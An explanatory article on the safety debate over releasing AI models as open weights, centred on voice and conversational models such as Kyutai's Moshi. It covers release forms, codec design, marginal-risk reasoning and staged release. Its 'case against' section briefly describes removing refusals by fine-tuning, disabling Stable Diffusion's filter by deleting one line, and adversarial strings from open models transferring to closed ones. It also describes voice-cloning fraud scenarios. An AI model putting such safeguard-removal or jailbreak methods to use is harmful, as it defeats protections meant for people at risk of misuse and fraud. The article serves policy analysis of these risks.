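# Open-weight and closed AI models: the safety debate over releasing voice and conversational models

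## Ways of releasing a model, and how voice models work

An open-weight artificial intelligence (AI) model is one that anyone can download and run. A closed model stays with its developer, and other people can use it only through an app or a programming interface. The difference matters for safety because a download passes control to whoever holds the copy. That person can study and improve the model, but can also remove its protections or use it in ways the developer forbids. Researchers, companies and governments have debated this mostly in relation to large text models. Voice models, which read text aloud, imitate a speaker or hold a conversation, pose the same problem and also carry other dangers. One example of a voice model is Moshi, a conversational model that the Paris laboratory Kyutai published in September 2024.

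### What a developer can release

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They set how strongly each node of a neural network affects the next, and so determine the output for a given input. To run the model, a user also needs its architecture (the plan of the network) and a program that carries out the calculation. The weights are the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading general-purpose model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

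Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. These refusals are one kind of safeguard (any measure intended to prevent harmful use), and they are encoded in the weights. Other safeguards, such as filters, consent checks and monitoring, are mostly part of the service around the model, so a person who downloads the weights can leave them out.

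Developers can release a model in several ways that fall between keeping it secret and making it fully public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places these on a gradient, using systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022. The table orders the main forms of release by how much control the developer keeps.

| Form of release | Who can run the model | Who can inspect the weights | Who can alter it | Who can monitor its use | Who can withdraw it |
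|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Hosted service | Customers, on the provider's computers | The developer | The developer; customers within limits, if the service offers fine-tuning | The provider | The provider, for everyone at once |
| Gated download | Users who log in and accept conditions | The same users | The same users | Each user; the developer knows only who downloaded | The developer can close the download, but copies remain |
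| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone | Anyone | Whoever runs a copy, for that copy only | Nobody, once copies exist |
| Open source, with code and data documentation | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone, together with the training method | Anyone, including by building an equivalent from scratch | Whoever runs a copy, for that copy only | Nobody, once copies exist |

When a developer keeps a model for internal use, outsiders may not know it exists. If the developer announces it, outsiders see only the samples the developer picked, which are weak evidence of how the model generally behaves. Solaiman's examples of such models are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher.

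A hosted service gives access to a model running on the provider's computers. The simplest version is an app or a website. A programming interface lets customers build the model into their own products, and some interfaces also let them fine-tune it without receiving the weights. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the provider can still update filters, monitor patterns of use, revoke a customer's access or shut the whole system down. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, found accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported them, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

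This control has limits. A provider sees requests and answers but not what the customer does with them afterwards, and attackers can get past filters with queries alone. Honest users also lose access when a provider withdraws a model. By contrast, Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that an organisation that holds the weights can keep running a model after its developer has dropped it or changed the commercial terms.

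Some developers make a model more open over time. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it studied possible harms. Stability AI tried a similar approach in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which it first offered as a hosted model, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. A staged release depends on keeping the weights secure until the developer publishes them.

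A gated download requires the user to log in and accept conditions first, and some developers also vet each applicant. Either way, the files end up on the user's own machine. Solaiman considers gating unreliable as a technical mechanism because recipients can pass the weights on, though she grants that it is still a barrier. If someone other than the developer offers a copy, called a mirror, without a login, anyone who finds it can bypass the gate.

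Developers cannot control access to a model once they release its weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe such a release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A platform such as Hugging Face, where many developers post their models, can take a model's page down. Bengio and colleagues regard that as a real obstacle for casual misusers but a weak one for determined people, who can look for a copy hosted elsewhere. The host of a closed model can also fix a fault for all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it.

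### Open-weight and open-source

A downloadable model is not necessarily "open source", though companies and journalists often use the term for any model that can be downloaded. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release training data that it cannot share. Shivam also requires access to the training data, and Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree about which components must be released for a model to count as open source.

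Anyone may obtain the weights of Meta's Llama models, but the licence restricts what users do with them and Meta publishes no training code, so the models are open-weight but not open-source. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research community, also comes with data and code but carries restrictions on use. The research collective EleutherAI went further with its model GPT-J and released every component, including the dataset.

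The extra components usually make little difference to misuse, since anyone with the weights and a program to run them can already use the model's full abilities. They help a good deal with outside checking. With the weights alone, a researcher can test how a model behaves and examine its internal calculations, but needs a description of the training data to find out whose recordings went into a voice model.

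### Reading aloud, imitating and conversing

Text-to-speech, the oldest of the tasks relevant here, turns written text into speech in a voice the developer has chosen. Voice cloning uses a recording of a particular person to generate new speech that sounds like them. Speech-to-speech conversation systems answer spoken input aloud, so they have to determine both the wording and the delivery of a reply. These systems don't have to clone voices. Kyutai's researchers, for example, trained Moshi to keep to one voice.

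Many voice-cloning systems use a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents how a voice sounds. A network called an encoder computes the embedding from a recording. Developers train the encoder to produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same person, whatever the words, and dissimilar ones for different people. The similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is often measured by the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which is close to 1 when the voices are alike. Banks and telephone services can use this score to check a caller's identity. In a cloning system, a synthesiser takes a text and an embedding and generates speech in the matching voice, with no new training for the new speaker. Because the encoder is separate, a developer can publish the synthesiser and withhold the encoder.

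### One exchange through a chain of components

Suppose a woman calls a pharmacy's automated line and asks whether the shop is still open. She sounds worried, and a child is coughing in the background. Halfway through the answer, she interrupts to say she means the branch by the station.

Most voice assistants handle speech with a chain of separate components. A detector waits until the speaker seems to have stopped. A recogniser then turns the speech into text, a text model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. Volhejn (2025), in *Neural audio codecs*, written for Kyutai, observed that many language models with a voice interface still worked this way, and described the approach as a wrapper that works well in many cases but is not real speech understanding.

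In *Moshi*, Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) identify three weaknesses in the chain. Each component adds delay, and the total is typically several seconds, compared with an average of 230 milliseconds between human speakers in a study of ten languages. The transcript includes her question but not the worry in her voice or the cough. The chain is also designed for speakers who take turns, so it cannot properly handle her interruption, although overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20 per cent of speaking time.

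Some of these problems can be fixed within this design. *DuplexCascade* (2026) keeps the recogniser, text model and synthesiser, but replaces the separate pause detector with tokens from the text model that control when to speak. In the paper's own tests, it had the highest average turn-taking accuracy of the open systems compared. A chain can therefore cope with interruptions, but it still loses tone of voice wherever one component passes only plain text to the next.

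The chain makes oversight easier because both sides of the conversation exist as text at some point, and whoever runs the system can filter or log that text with ordinary tools. The components can also be released in different ways. For instance, an open-weight synthesiser can speak the words of a closed text model. The text model's provider can then still see and refuse requests, but only the user controls the voice.

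### The same exchange through a full-duplex model

A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. Moshi does this by working on sound directly, so it needs the sound as tokens, the items from a fixed list that language models predict one after another. A neural audio codec is a network that compresses sound into tokens and turns them back into sound.

Moshi's codec, Mimi, takes in audio at 24,000 samples a second and reduces it to 12.5 frames a second, each covering 80 milliseconds. It first represents each frame as a list of 512 numbers, then replaces the list with eight tokens, each pointing to one of 2,048 entries in a learned table. Seven of the tokens come from residual quantisation, in which the first table supplies the entry that best approximates the frame and each later table supplies the one that best approximates the remaining error, so the sum of the entries gets closer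 to the original with each table. The eighth token comes from a separate table, which the researchers trained to match the output of an existing speech-understanding model. It mainly carries what the speaker is saying, while the other seven carry finer detail of the sound. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11, each token takes 11 bits, and the whole stream needs 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits a second.

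Codec tokens differ from a speaker embedding, which is a single summary of a voice that leaves out the words as far as possible. The tokens change with every frame and carry the words and the voice together, along with emotions such as worry and sounds such as coughs.

When the woman speaks, Mimi turns her speech into eight tokens per frame. Moshi keeps a parallel stream of eight tokens for its own speech and a stream of one token for the text of what it is saying, which makes 17 tokens per frame. A large network, which starts from Kyutai's 7-billion-parameter text model Helium, runs once per frame and summarises the conversation so far. A smaller network then predicts the tokens within the frame one by one. If the large network predicted every token itself, it would have to run about 100 times for each second of a single voice, which is too often for live speech.

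Within each frame, Moshi predicts the text token first and then generates the sound based on it. The researchers call this "Inner Monologue" and found in experiments that it considerably improved the language Moshi produced. No component has to signal the end of a turn. While the woman talks, Moshi keeps generating its own stream, which decodes to near silence. When she interrupts, Moshi's next prediction takes into account both her words and whatever it is saying at that moment. Moshi learned these dynamics partly from 2,000 hours of telephone calls with each speaker on a separate channel. The theoretical delay is 160 milliseconds, or two frames, and Défossez and colleagues report about 200 in practice.

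Moshi generates text only for its own side of the conversation. An operator who wants to screen a transcript of what callers say has to add a speech recogniser, which a chain of separate models already includes.

Text-to-speech and speech recognition systems can share the same architecture and training data. The model acts as text-to-speech if the text runs ahead of the audio, and as a recogniser if the audio runs ahead. Kyutai's *Moshi open-source release* describes this as a by-product of the method. Assessing what a published voice model can do therefore partly means considering what others could turn it into.

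### Why voice raises questions of its own

The usual worry about open frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, is that their knowledge and skill might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Tse and colleagues build their risk framework around such dangers. A voice cloner can do harm without that knowledge, because its output can be mistaken for the voice of a particular person. The victims include both the person imitated and the person deceived, and the person imitated can't easily change a compromised voice the way they could change a password.

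A call also gives people less time to check a suspicious story than a letter does, because they have to respond within seconds, perhaps to a voice that sounds like a relative in trouble. A system that answers quickly and handles interruptions gives the listener fewer signs that something is wrong. The same abilities make it useful to people who cannot type or see a screen, so a developer can hardly remove the danger by making the model worse at conversation.

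The remaining difference is size, which is probably the most important one for the release debate. Running or fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. There is no comparable hurdle for voice models. Moshi runs in real time on a laptop, according to Kyutai. Its later text-to-speech model, Pocket TTS, has 100 million parameters, about a seventieth as many as Helium, and can clone a voice from an audio sample when a user runs it locally, as Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* explains. Kyutai measured a delay of about 200 milliseconds before the first sound and a speed of roughly six times real time on a MacBook Air, using two processor cores and no graphics chip, according to its *Pocket TTS* documentation.

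Policy written for frontier models can leave out systems this small. In its 2024 report on open model weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) assessed marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Its baseline of existing technology included foundation models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Moshi and Pocket TTS are both below that size, so a similar assessment would count them as part of the baseline rather than as releases to examine.

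Both concerns can still apply to a single product. Unmute, which Kyutai announced in May 2025, is a modular chain that lets any text model listen and speak. Anyone who assembles such a chain gets both the text model's knowledge and the synthesiser's voice, and a safety assessment of either component alone would miss the combination.

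## The arguments for and against open release, and how to compare them

Supporters and critics of open release mostly agree about what it changes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks) from closed ones: wider access, freer alteration, local use, the developer's inability to withdraw them, and the developer's inability to monitor their use. Each property can help or harm. For example, because the developer never receives the data from a model run locally, a hospital can keep its patients' recordings private, but a fraudster can also escape the developer's notice. The two sides disagree about how much these properties matter for a particular model and what to compare its release with.

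### The case against

One argument against open release is that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. Developers test a model with its safeguards in place, so the tests do not show that it is safe in the hands of a determined misuser, who will remove them.

Some safeguards are easier to remove than others. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, report that a user could disable the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code, because the filter was a separate step that ran after the model. Removing a trained refusal requires fine-tuning. Adding a new dangerous ability is harder, since the user needs a suitable dataset, computing power and skill. Published weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers used two open language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute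 strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

The best reply is that closed models' safeguards fail too. Users "jailbreak" these models by wording requests so that the model answers something it was supposed to refuse, and some services let customers fine-tune refusals away. Kapoor and colleagues therefore object to treating closed release as safe by default. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that President Biden ordered in October 2023, accepts this point but notes that a host can screen what customers send and mix safety examples into their fine-tuning data, and that neither measure works reliably once the weights are public. Releasing the weights of a voice-cloning model removes even more protection, because most of its safeguards are in the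 hosted service and don't come with the download.

Another argument against open release is that developers can't monitor what people do with a model on their own computers, so some misusers whom a host would have caught will carry on. In its comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had found several state-linked hacking groups using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to support cyberattacks, and had disrupted their operations. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells hosted access, but its reasoning is sound, though limited. The case is evidence that a host can catch some misusers, but we can't tell from it how many OpenAI missed or whether the groups moved to other tools.

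Monitoring also works only where misuse looks different from ordinary use. Kapoor and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders both ask models to find flaws in software, so a host may not be able to tell from a request which of them sent it. Much voice cloning is similarly ambiguous. A request for a cloned voice to say "I've lost my phone, can you call me on this number?" could come from a fraudster or from someone making a radio play. Some monitoring is still possible after open release, because many people run open-weight models on rented computers, and companies that specialise in hosting such models know which ones their customers use. A developer could agree on checks with those companies, but not with people who run the models on their own computers.

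The remaining objection is that nobody can recall a model once it is released. Because developers discover some faults only after people start using a model, they need more confidence in its safety to publish it than to host it. Seger and colleagues add that users may not want a repaired version. A software update usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes a capability, so users who want that capability have a reason to keep the old copy. Some developers make recall even harder. NTIA cites the French company Mistral AI, which distributed its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

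However, permanence makes a release worse only if the model is harmful. If the model adds no danger, permanence is an advantage because scientists can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Kapoor and colleagues note that this is often impossible with closed models because their developers regularly retire them. The strength of the objection to permanence therefore depends on how likely and how severe the harm is.

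### The case for

Much of the case for openness comes from experience with software. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told NTIA that it expected many kinds of benefits, based partly on an analogy with three decades of open-source software and partly on developments since the launch of ChatGPT (CDT, 2024). Seger and colleagues agree that openness has so far brought large net benefits in software and in most AI development, but they doubt that the analogy will hold for the most capable future models. Their doubts bear on each of the arguments below.

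The inspection argument for open release is that developers overlook faults and have little incentive to publicise the ones they find. Outsiders who can examine and alter a model will find more faults, so publishing the weights should make models safer. Some research needs the weights. Researchers have to read and change a model's internal calculations to learn how they produce an answer, and they have to fine-tune a model to find out what it could do after fine-tuning.

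Seger and colleagues reply that developers could provide most of this without publishing, through outside audits, special interfaces for researchers, or rewards for people who report faults. When OpenAI offered such rewards for ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions, but few reported anything its own testers had not already found. The testers may have been thorough, or people who can only send queries may not get far. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that a developer that grants access can choose friendly auditors and steer research by deciding what to permit. Open weights remove this control, but they do not guarantee that anyone will look for faults, and a fault that is found remains in every copy that nobody updates. Academic groups also often lack the computing power to run the largest models, though this matters less for a model as small as Moshi.

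Supporters also argue that wide release should favour defenders, because attackers will get capable tools anyway and defenders do better if they have the same tools and can adapt them. NTIA mentions Security-BERT, a model for detecting cyber threats fine-tuned from an open model. An organisation can run such a tool on confidential data without sending the data to anyone.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on the case. Seger and colleagues use a set of factors from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe: whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether it can use the knowledge, how many people will work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how easily it spreads. These factors favour defenders in ordinary software, because attackers tend to find flaws anyway, and a patch usually fixes a flaw completely and reaches users automatically. They favour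 defenders less in AI models, because faults are harder to trace and repairs are often partial. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that opening AI models favours attack more than opening software does.

For voice cloning, the factors conflict. Fraudsters can already use commercial services and earlier open models, so a new release may give them little. Researchers building detectors of synthetic speech can use the new model to generate training examples. But fraudsters can use the model as soon as it is released, while a detector doesn't protect anyone until a bank or telephone company installs it.

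Privacy and independence are a more straightforward argument for open release. Some users cannot send their data to an outside company or cannot risk losing a service they depend on, so an open-weight model can meet needs that a hosted one cannot. Privacy is especially important for speech, because a recording of a conversation identifies the speaker as well as revealing what was said. The counterargument is that the same privacy that protects a patient also prevents the developer from detecting fraud. A host can promise not to store recordings, but users have to trust that promise. People who run an open-weight model on a rented server also give up some privacy and independence.

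Finally, supporters argue that a few companies should not decide alone what widely used models may do or who profits from them. Open weights spread this control by letting others adapt models to their own languages and standards and compete with the original developer. Kapoor and colleagues add that if many products depend on one model, they may all fail in the same way, and that customised models reduce this danger.

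Seger and colleagues separate four things that people call "democratising" AI: taking part in its development, using it, sharing its profits, and governing it. They think open release helps most with development and least with governance. Even in development, the largest models remain out of reach for groups without money, data and specialists, and the original developer can use outsiders' improvements in its own products. The resource problem is much smaller for voice models of Moshi's size, which a university group can realistically fine-tune. The governance problem remains, because everyone who downloads a published voice cloner can decide how to use it, while the people whose voices they copy have no say.

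### Measuring what a release adds

All seven arguments have some force, but none is quantitative. Kapoor and colleagues propose comparing them by marginal risk, the harm a release adds. Their method, adapted from computer security, has six steps that take the analyst through an attack from beginning to end. The following list applies these steps to voice-cloning fraud.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies who does what, and with which resources. Suppose a fraudster telephones a man in his granddaughter's voice and asks for an urgent bank transfer. The fraudster needs a recording of her, a cloning model, the man's number and an account to receive the money. "Voice fraud" would be too broad, because defeating a bank's voice check involves a different victim and different defences.
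2. **Establish the existing risk.** The analyst estimates how often the crime would happen without the release. People posed as relatives on the telephone before voice cloning existed, and fraudsters who want a clone have other sources.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** The grandfather can hang up and call her usual number, and his bank can delay an unusual payment. Commercial cloning services can demand proof of consent. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of how well such measures work, since a list of them does not show that they protect anyone.
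4. **Find evidence of marginal risk.** The analyst looks for frauds that succeed because of the release and would otherwise have failed or never been attempted. A more realistic voice matters only if the available ones were too poor to convince the victim. An unmonitored model matters only if monitoring was stopping people.
5. **Judge how easily society can defend itself against the new risk.** Banks and families may adapt, and the released model may help researchers to build detectors.
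6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Here these would include the quality of competing cloners, how quickly fraudsters take up new tools, and whether banks will act.

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to assess seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. For voice cloning they chose Ovadya and Whittlestone's *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019). They found that it gave a clear account of the threat and its assumptions, but had little analysis of how much harm such scams were already causing or how well companies' defences worked, and hardly any direct comparison with closed models. A study with such gaps cannot by itself show that openness increases harm, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that the gaps do not make it wrong.

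The method can also produce clear results. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk for intimate images made without a person's consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open image models let unskilled people make them of specific individuals, documented incidents had already caused harm, and the models were small enough to run on a phone. They found little marginal risk for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones as well. Voice cloning resembles the image case because the models are small and can be used to target particular people, but the defences differ. Websites can remove an image after someone posts it, whereas a fraudulent call is private and soon over, although the fraudster still has to get the money out through a bank.

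The comparison at the centre of the method fits into a formula:

added harm = (attempts × success rate with the release − attempts × success rate without it) × loss per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows the same order for language models, first estimating the risk without the model, from historical rates, case studies and expert judgement, and then the risk with it. In an invented example of the formula, fraudsters make 10,000 calls a year without the release, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000. With the release, they make 12,000 calls and 2.5% succeed. Successful frauds rise from 200 to 300, so the release adds 100 × $5,000 = $500,000 in losses a year.

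Now suppose that every fraudster switches from a paid cloning service to the open model, but the number of calls and the success rate stay the same. The release adds no harm, even though investigators would find that all 200 frauds used the open model. The number of crimes committed with a model therefore does not measure the harm its release adds.

Before-and-after comparisons can mislead too. Suppose that in the year of the release, banks start calling customers back before large transfers for unrelated reasons, which halves the success rate of fraud both with and without the release. There are now 150 successful frauds (12,000 × 1.25%), down from 200 the year before, and the release seems harmless. But without the release there would have been only 100 (10,000 × 1%), so it still adds 50 frauds, or $250,000. An analyst should count a defence as a benefit of the release only if the release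 caused it.

The result is also sensitive to small errors, because it is a difference between two uncertain numbers. In the original example, if the success rate with the release is between 2% and 3%, the added harm is between $200,000 and $800,000. And the formula assumes the average loss stays the same, which might not hold if better voices persuade people to send larger sums.

Kapoor and colleagues name three limits of their method. It does not weigh a release's benefits against its harms, or count what society loses if the developer withholds the model. It covers only known dangers. It can show where developers, platforms and others should cooperate, but cannot make them do so.

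### A baseline that moves

A more basic objection is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each of ten voice models adds 5% to the harm that existed just before it. Every developer can truthfully say its own contribution is small, but together the ten releases raise harm by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The increments also grow, from 5 for the first release to almost 8 for the tenth if harm starts at 100. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons with a developer's own previous open release as a basis for releasing the next one.

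Developers also have some freedom to choose a baseline that suits them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that AI companies use inconsistent baselines, whereas most mature safety-critical industries compare the risk that remains after precautions with limits set in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists some open choices, such as whether the baseline includes current AI systems and, if so, whether a company may count its own. It also recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in a common cause of death is much worse than a 5% rise in a rare one.

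Still, when predicting the effect of one decision, it is correct to let the baseline move with the current state of the world. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions: it is greater for open-weight than for closed models, greater for large foundation models than for other technology, and greater for future open models than for those already published. The last condition follows from the fact that a release can't be undone, so a government or developer can hold back only what is not yet public. If an equally good voice cloner is already on thousands of computers, withholding another one protects few people.

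The mistake is to use the answer as a rule for a whole series of decisions. NTIA itself warns that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe. Adding a fixed ceiling to the moving comparison would solve much of the problem. If total harm may rise no more than 20% above its original level, the fourth of the ten releases would break the limit by bringing the increase to about 22%. However, somebody would have to set the ceiling and measure the total, which no single developer can do. The objection also shows only that total harm can grow large unnoticed, not that it outweighs the benefits, which can compound in the same way.

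A comparison on the day of release may also underestimate the harm a model adds, because later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further, as Tse and colleagues point out. They advise developers to test again whenever the training data, design or form of release changes materially.

NTIA received 332 public comments, and most of those that discussed marginal risk accepted it as the right framework. In July 2024, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, including on how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and prepare to act. In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) presented these recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available, which is a stronger endorsement than the report's evidence justifies.

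The NTIA report describes voice cloning as a way to deceive people in cyberattacks, and suggests that such deception may be where open weights help attackers most in the near term. But the report's size threshold excludes models as small as Moshi. NTIA acknowledges this limitation, noting that size may be a poor guide to performance, especially for models that do not work with text.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

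NTIA also pointed out that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release may come only afterward. No framework removes this problem, but one response is to release a model in stages and observe the effects of each stage.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February and a version with 355 million in May. A version with 774 million followed, then one with 1.5 billion in November. As reasons for publishing the larger versions, OpenAI cited minimal evidence of misuse and what it had learned about beneficial uses and from its research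 partners.

The outcome is reassuring about GPT-2 but is a weak test of the method. OpenAI could not observe what people did with copies on their own machines, so it knew only about misuse that came to light in other ways. Good behaviour by users of a small model also does not show what they would do with a much better one. OpenAI switched to hosting with GPT-3 in 2020. It said that it found the uses of its models hard to predict, wanted to be able to change access if any proved harmful, and needed the income.

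Other developers can combine the two approaches by hosting a model first and publishing the weights later. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends this order, and recommends publishing the weights only if the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, illustrates how much waiting might help.

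Suppose a developer is choosing between open release and hosting for the next two years and does not know whether its model is harmful. Open release yields a benefit of 10 a year if the model is harmless and a loss of 50 a year if it is harmful, and it cannot be reversed. Hosting yields a benefit of 6 a year in either case, less than 10 because fewer people can use and adapt the model. The first year of hosting reveals whether the model is harmful, so the developer then releases a harmless model openly and keeps hosting a harmful one. Let *p* be the chance that the model is harmful.

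| Choice | Total if harmless | Total if harmful | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at once | 10 + 10 = 20 | −50 − 50 = −100 | 20 − 120*p* |
| Host for a year, then decide | 6 + 10 = 16 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 16 − 4*p* |
| Host for both years | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 |

Opening at once is better than waiting a year if 20 − 120*p* is greater than 16 − 4*p*, so *p* must be below 4/116, or about 3.4%. It is better than hosting for both years if *p* is below 8/120, or about 6.7%. The first threshold is lower because waiting gives the developer a chance to learn. At a 5% chance of harm, the expected total is 14 for opening at once, 12 for permanent hosting and 15.8 for waiting a year. A developer that considered only opening at once and permanent hosting would therefore open at once, even though waiting has a higher expected total.

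The threshold depends heavily on how bad the harm is. If a harmful model causes harm of 10 a year instead of 50, opening at once is the better choice as long as the chance that the model is harmful is below about 11%. If it causes harm of 500 a year, the threshold falls to 0.4%. This helps explain why people who accept the same reasoning reach different conclusions. Seger and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and they recommend against opening some of these at first. Their conclusion does not automatically apply to a voice model whose main danger is fraud.

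The calculation also assumes that a year of hosting shows whether the model is harmful. It may not, because the host's filters and consent checks stay in place all year, and the harms of open use may appear only when someone removes them. Suppose hosting reveals a harmful model only half the time, and the developer opens the model whenever it has seen no problem. The threshold for opening at once then rises to about 4.5%. If hosting reveals nothing, the threshold rises to 6.7%, and waiting a year before opening is never the best choice. The developer should open the model immediately if the chance of harm is below 6.7% and keep it closed if the chance is higher. If the initial chance of harm was 10% and hosting reveals half of all harmful models, a year without trouble lowers that chance only to about 5%.

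Developers can make the hosted year more informative. OpenAI told NTIA that testing before an open release should include versions fine-tuned for harmful purposes, as a misuser might do. Seger and colleagues suggest looking at how many safeguards the host had to add, since users of the open version could bypass all of them. For a voice-cloning service, records of blocked requests would give some idea of how many people want to misuse it, but not how many would succeed.

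Waiting also has no benefit if the weights leak, as Stable Diffusion's did, and a rival's release may have the same effect. If another developer is certain to publish an equivalent model after one year, the first developer's decision affects only the first year, and anything it learns comes too late to use. Immediate open release is then the better choice if *p* is below 6.7%. If the rival publishes immediately, waiting prevents almost no harm. Hugging Face (2024) told NTIA that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. The company has an interest in saying this because it hosts open models, and its claim doesn't cover how long each open model took to appear, which matters most here. Voice models are cheaper to build than the largest text models, so their developers have more reason to expect a rival.

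There are two reasons not to rely too much on this argument. First, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take their competitors' future releases into account, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. They might all prefer that everyone wait, but none gains by waiting alone, so Seger and colleagues think staged release may need industry-wide regulation. Second, delay can be useful even when a release is inevitable. OpenAI expects today's most advanced abilities to spread eventually, and compares a limited early release to how security researchers keep a flaw secret until others have had time to fix it. For voice cloning, a year's delay would give banks time to stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity.

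## What Kyutai released with Moshi and what it tested first

Kyutai is a non-profit laboratory for open AI research. The telecoms group iliad, the shipping company CMA CGM and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences founded it in November 2023. Its first six scientists had all worked with large technology companies' laboratories in the United States. In the press release for Moshi's first demonstration, Kyutai (2024) said it intended to share all its models freely, along with the software and know-how behind them. Its founders fund it to publish, so finding a model unsafe to share would be awkward for Kyutai. This gives it an interest in the release debate opposite to that of a company selling hosted access.

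Kyutai demonstrated Moshi in Paris on 3 July 2024, after six months of work by a team of eight. Researchers, investors and journalists talked to the prototype, and Kyutai put a demo online the same day. Staff presented Moshi as a possible coach or companion and had it play characters. They promised to publish the code and weights soon, so that others could study the model, modify it and extend its knowledge.

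Kyutai released the weights 11 weeks later, on 18 September. Before any member of the public used the demo, it had already announced that it would publish them, so the weeks of hosting did not inform that decision. Défossez and colleagues explain that while Kyutai hosted the demo, it could store a fingerprint of everything the demo generated and later check whether a recording had come from it. This works only for someone who controls the computer generating the speech, so Kyutai lost this form of control when it released the weights.

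### What the release contained

Kyutai published a technical report, the weights of Moshi and its codec Mimi, and code for running them in three programming frameworks. The Decoder (2024) reported that the laboratory had kept its July promise. Moshi came in two versions, Moshiko with a male voice and Moshika with a female voice.

Both released voices are artificial. According to The Decoder, the July demo used the voice of an actress named Alice, who had recorded monologues and dialogues in many styles. Kyutai replaced her voice before publishing the model. Otherwise, anyone could have downloaded a model that spoke in Alice's voice, and she could never have withdrawn it.

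Kyutai released the weights under the Creative Commons licence CC-BY 4.0, which requires users to credit Kyutai but does not restrict how they use the model. Commercial use is allowed, according to *Okay, But Please Don’t Stop Talking*. Kyutai released the Python code under the similarly permissive MIT licence.

Moshi needs about 16 GB of memory at full precision, or about 4 GB if a user stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, according to an announcement on Hugging Face. In tests by Défossez and colleagues, 4-bit storage lowered Moshi's score on a general-knowledge exam from 49.7 to 42.2 at best, but hardly changed the sound of its speech. Someone who cares more about a convincing voice than correct answers can therefore use cheap hardware.

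Kyutai called this an open-source release, but it does not meet the code or data requirements in the Open Source Initiative's definition. Kyutai released code for running the models but not for training them from scratch. Défossez and colleagues describe their main audio collection only as 7 million hours of "readily available audio content", mostly in English. Outsiders cannot tell from this description whose voices Moshi learned from.

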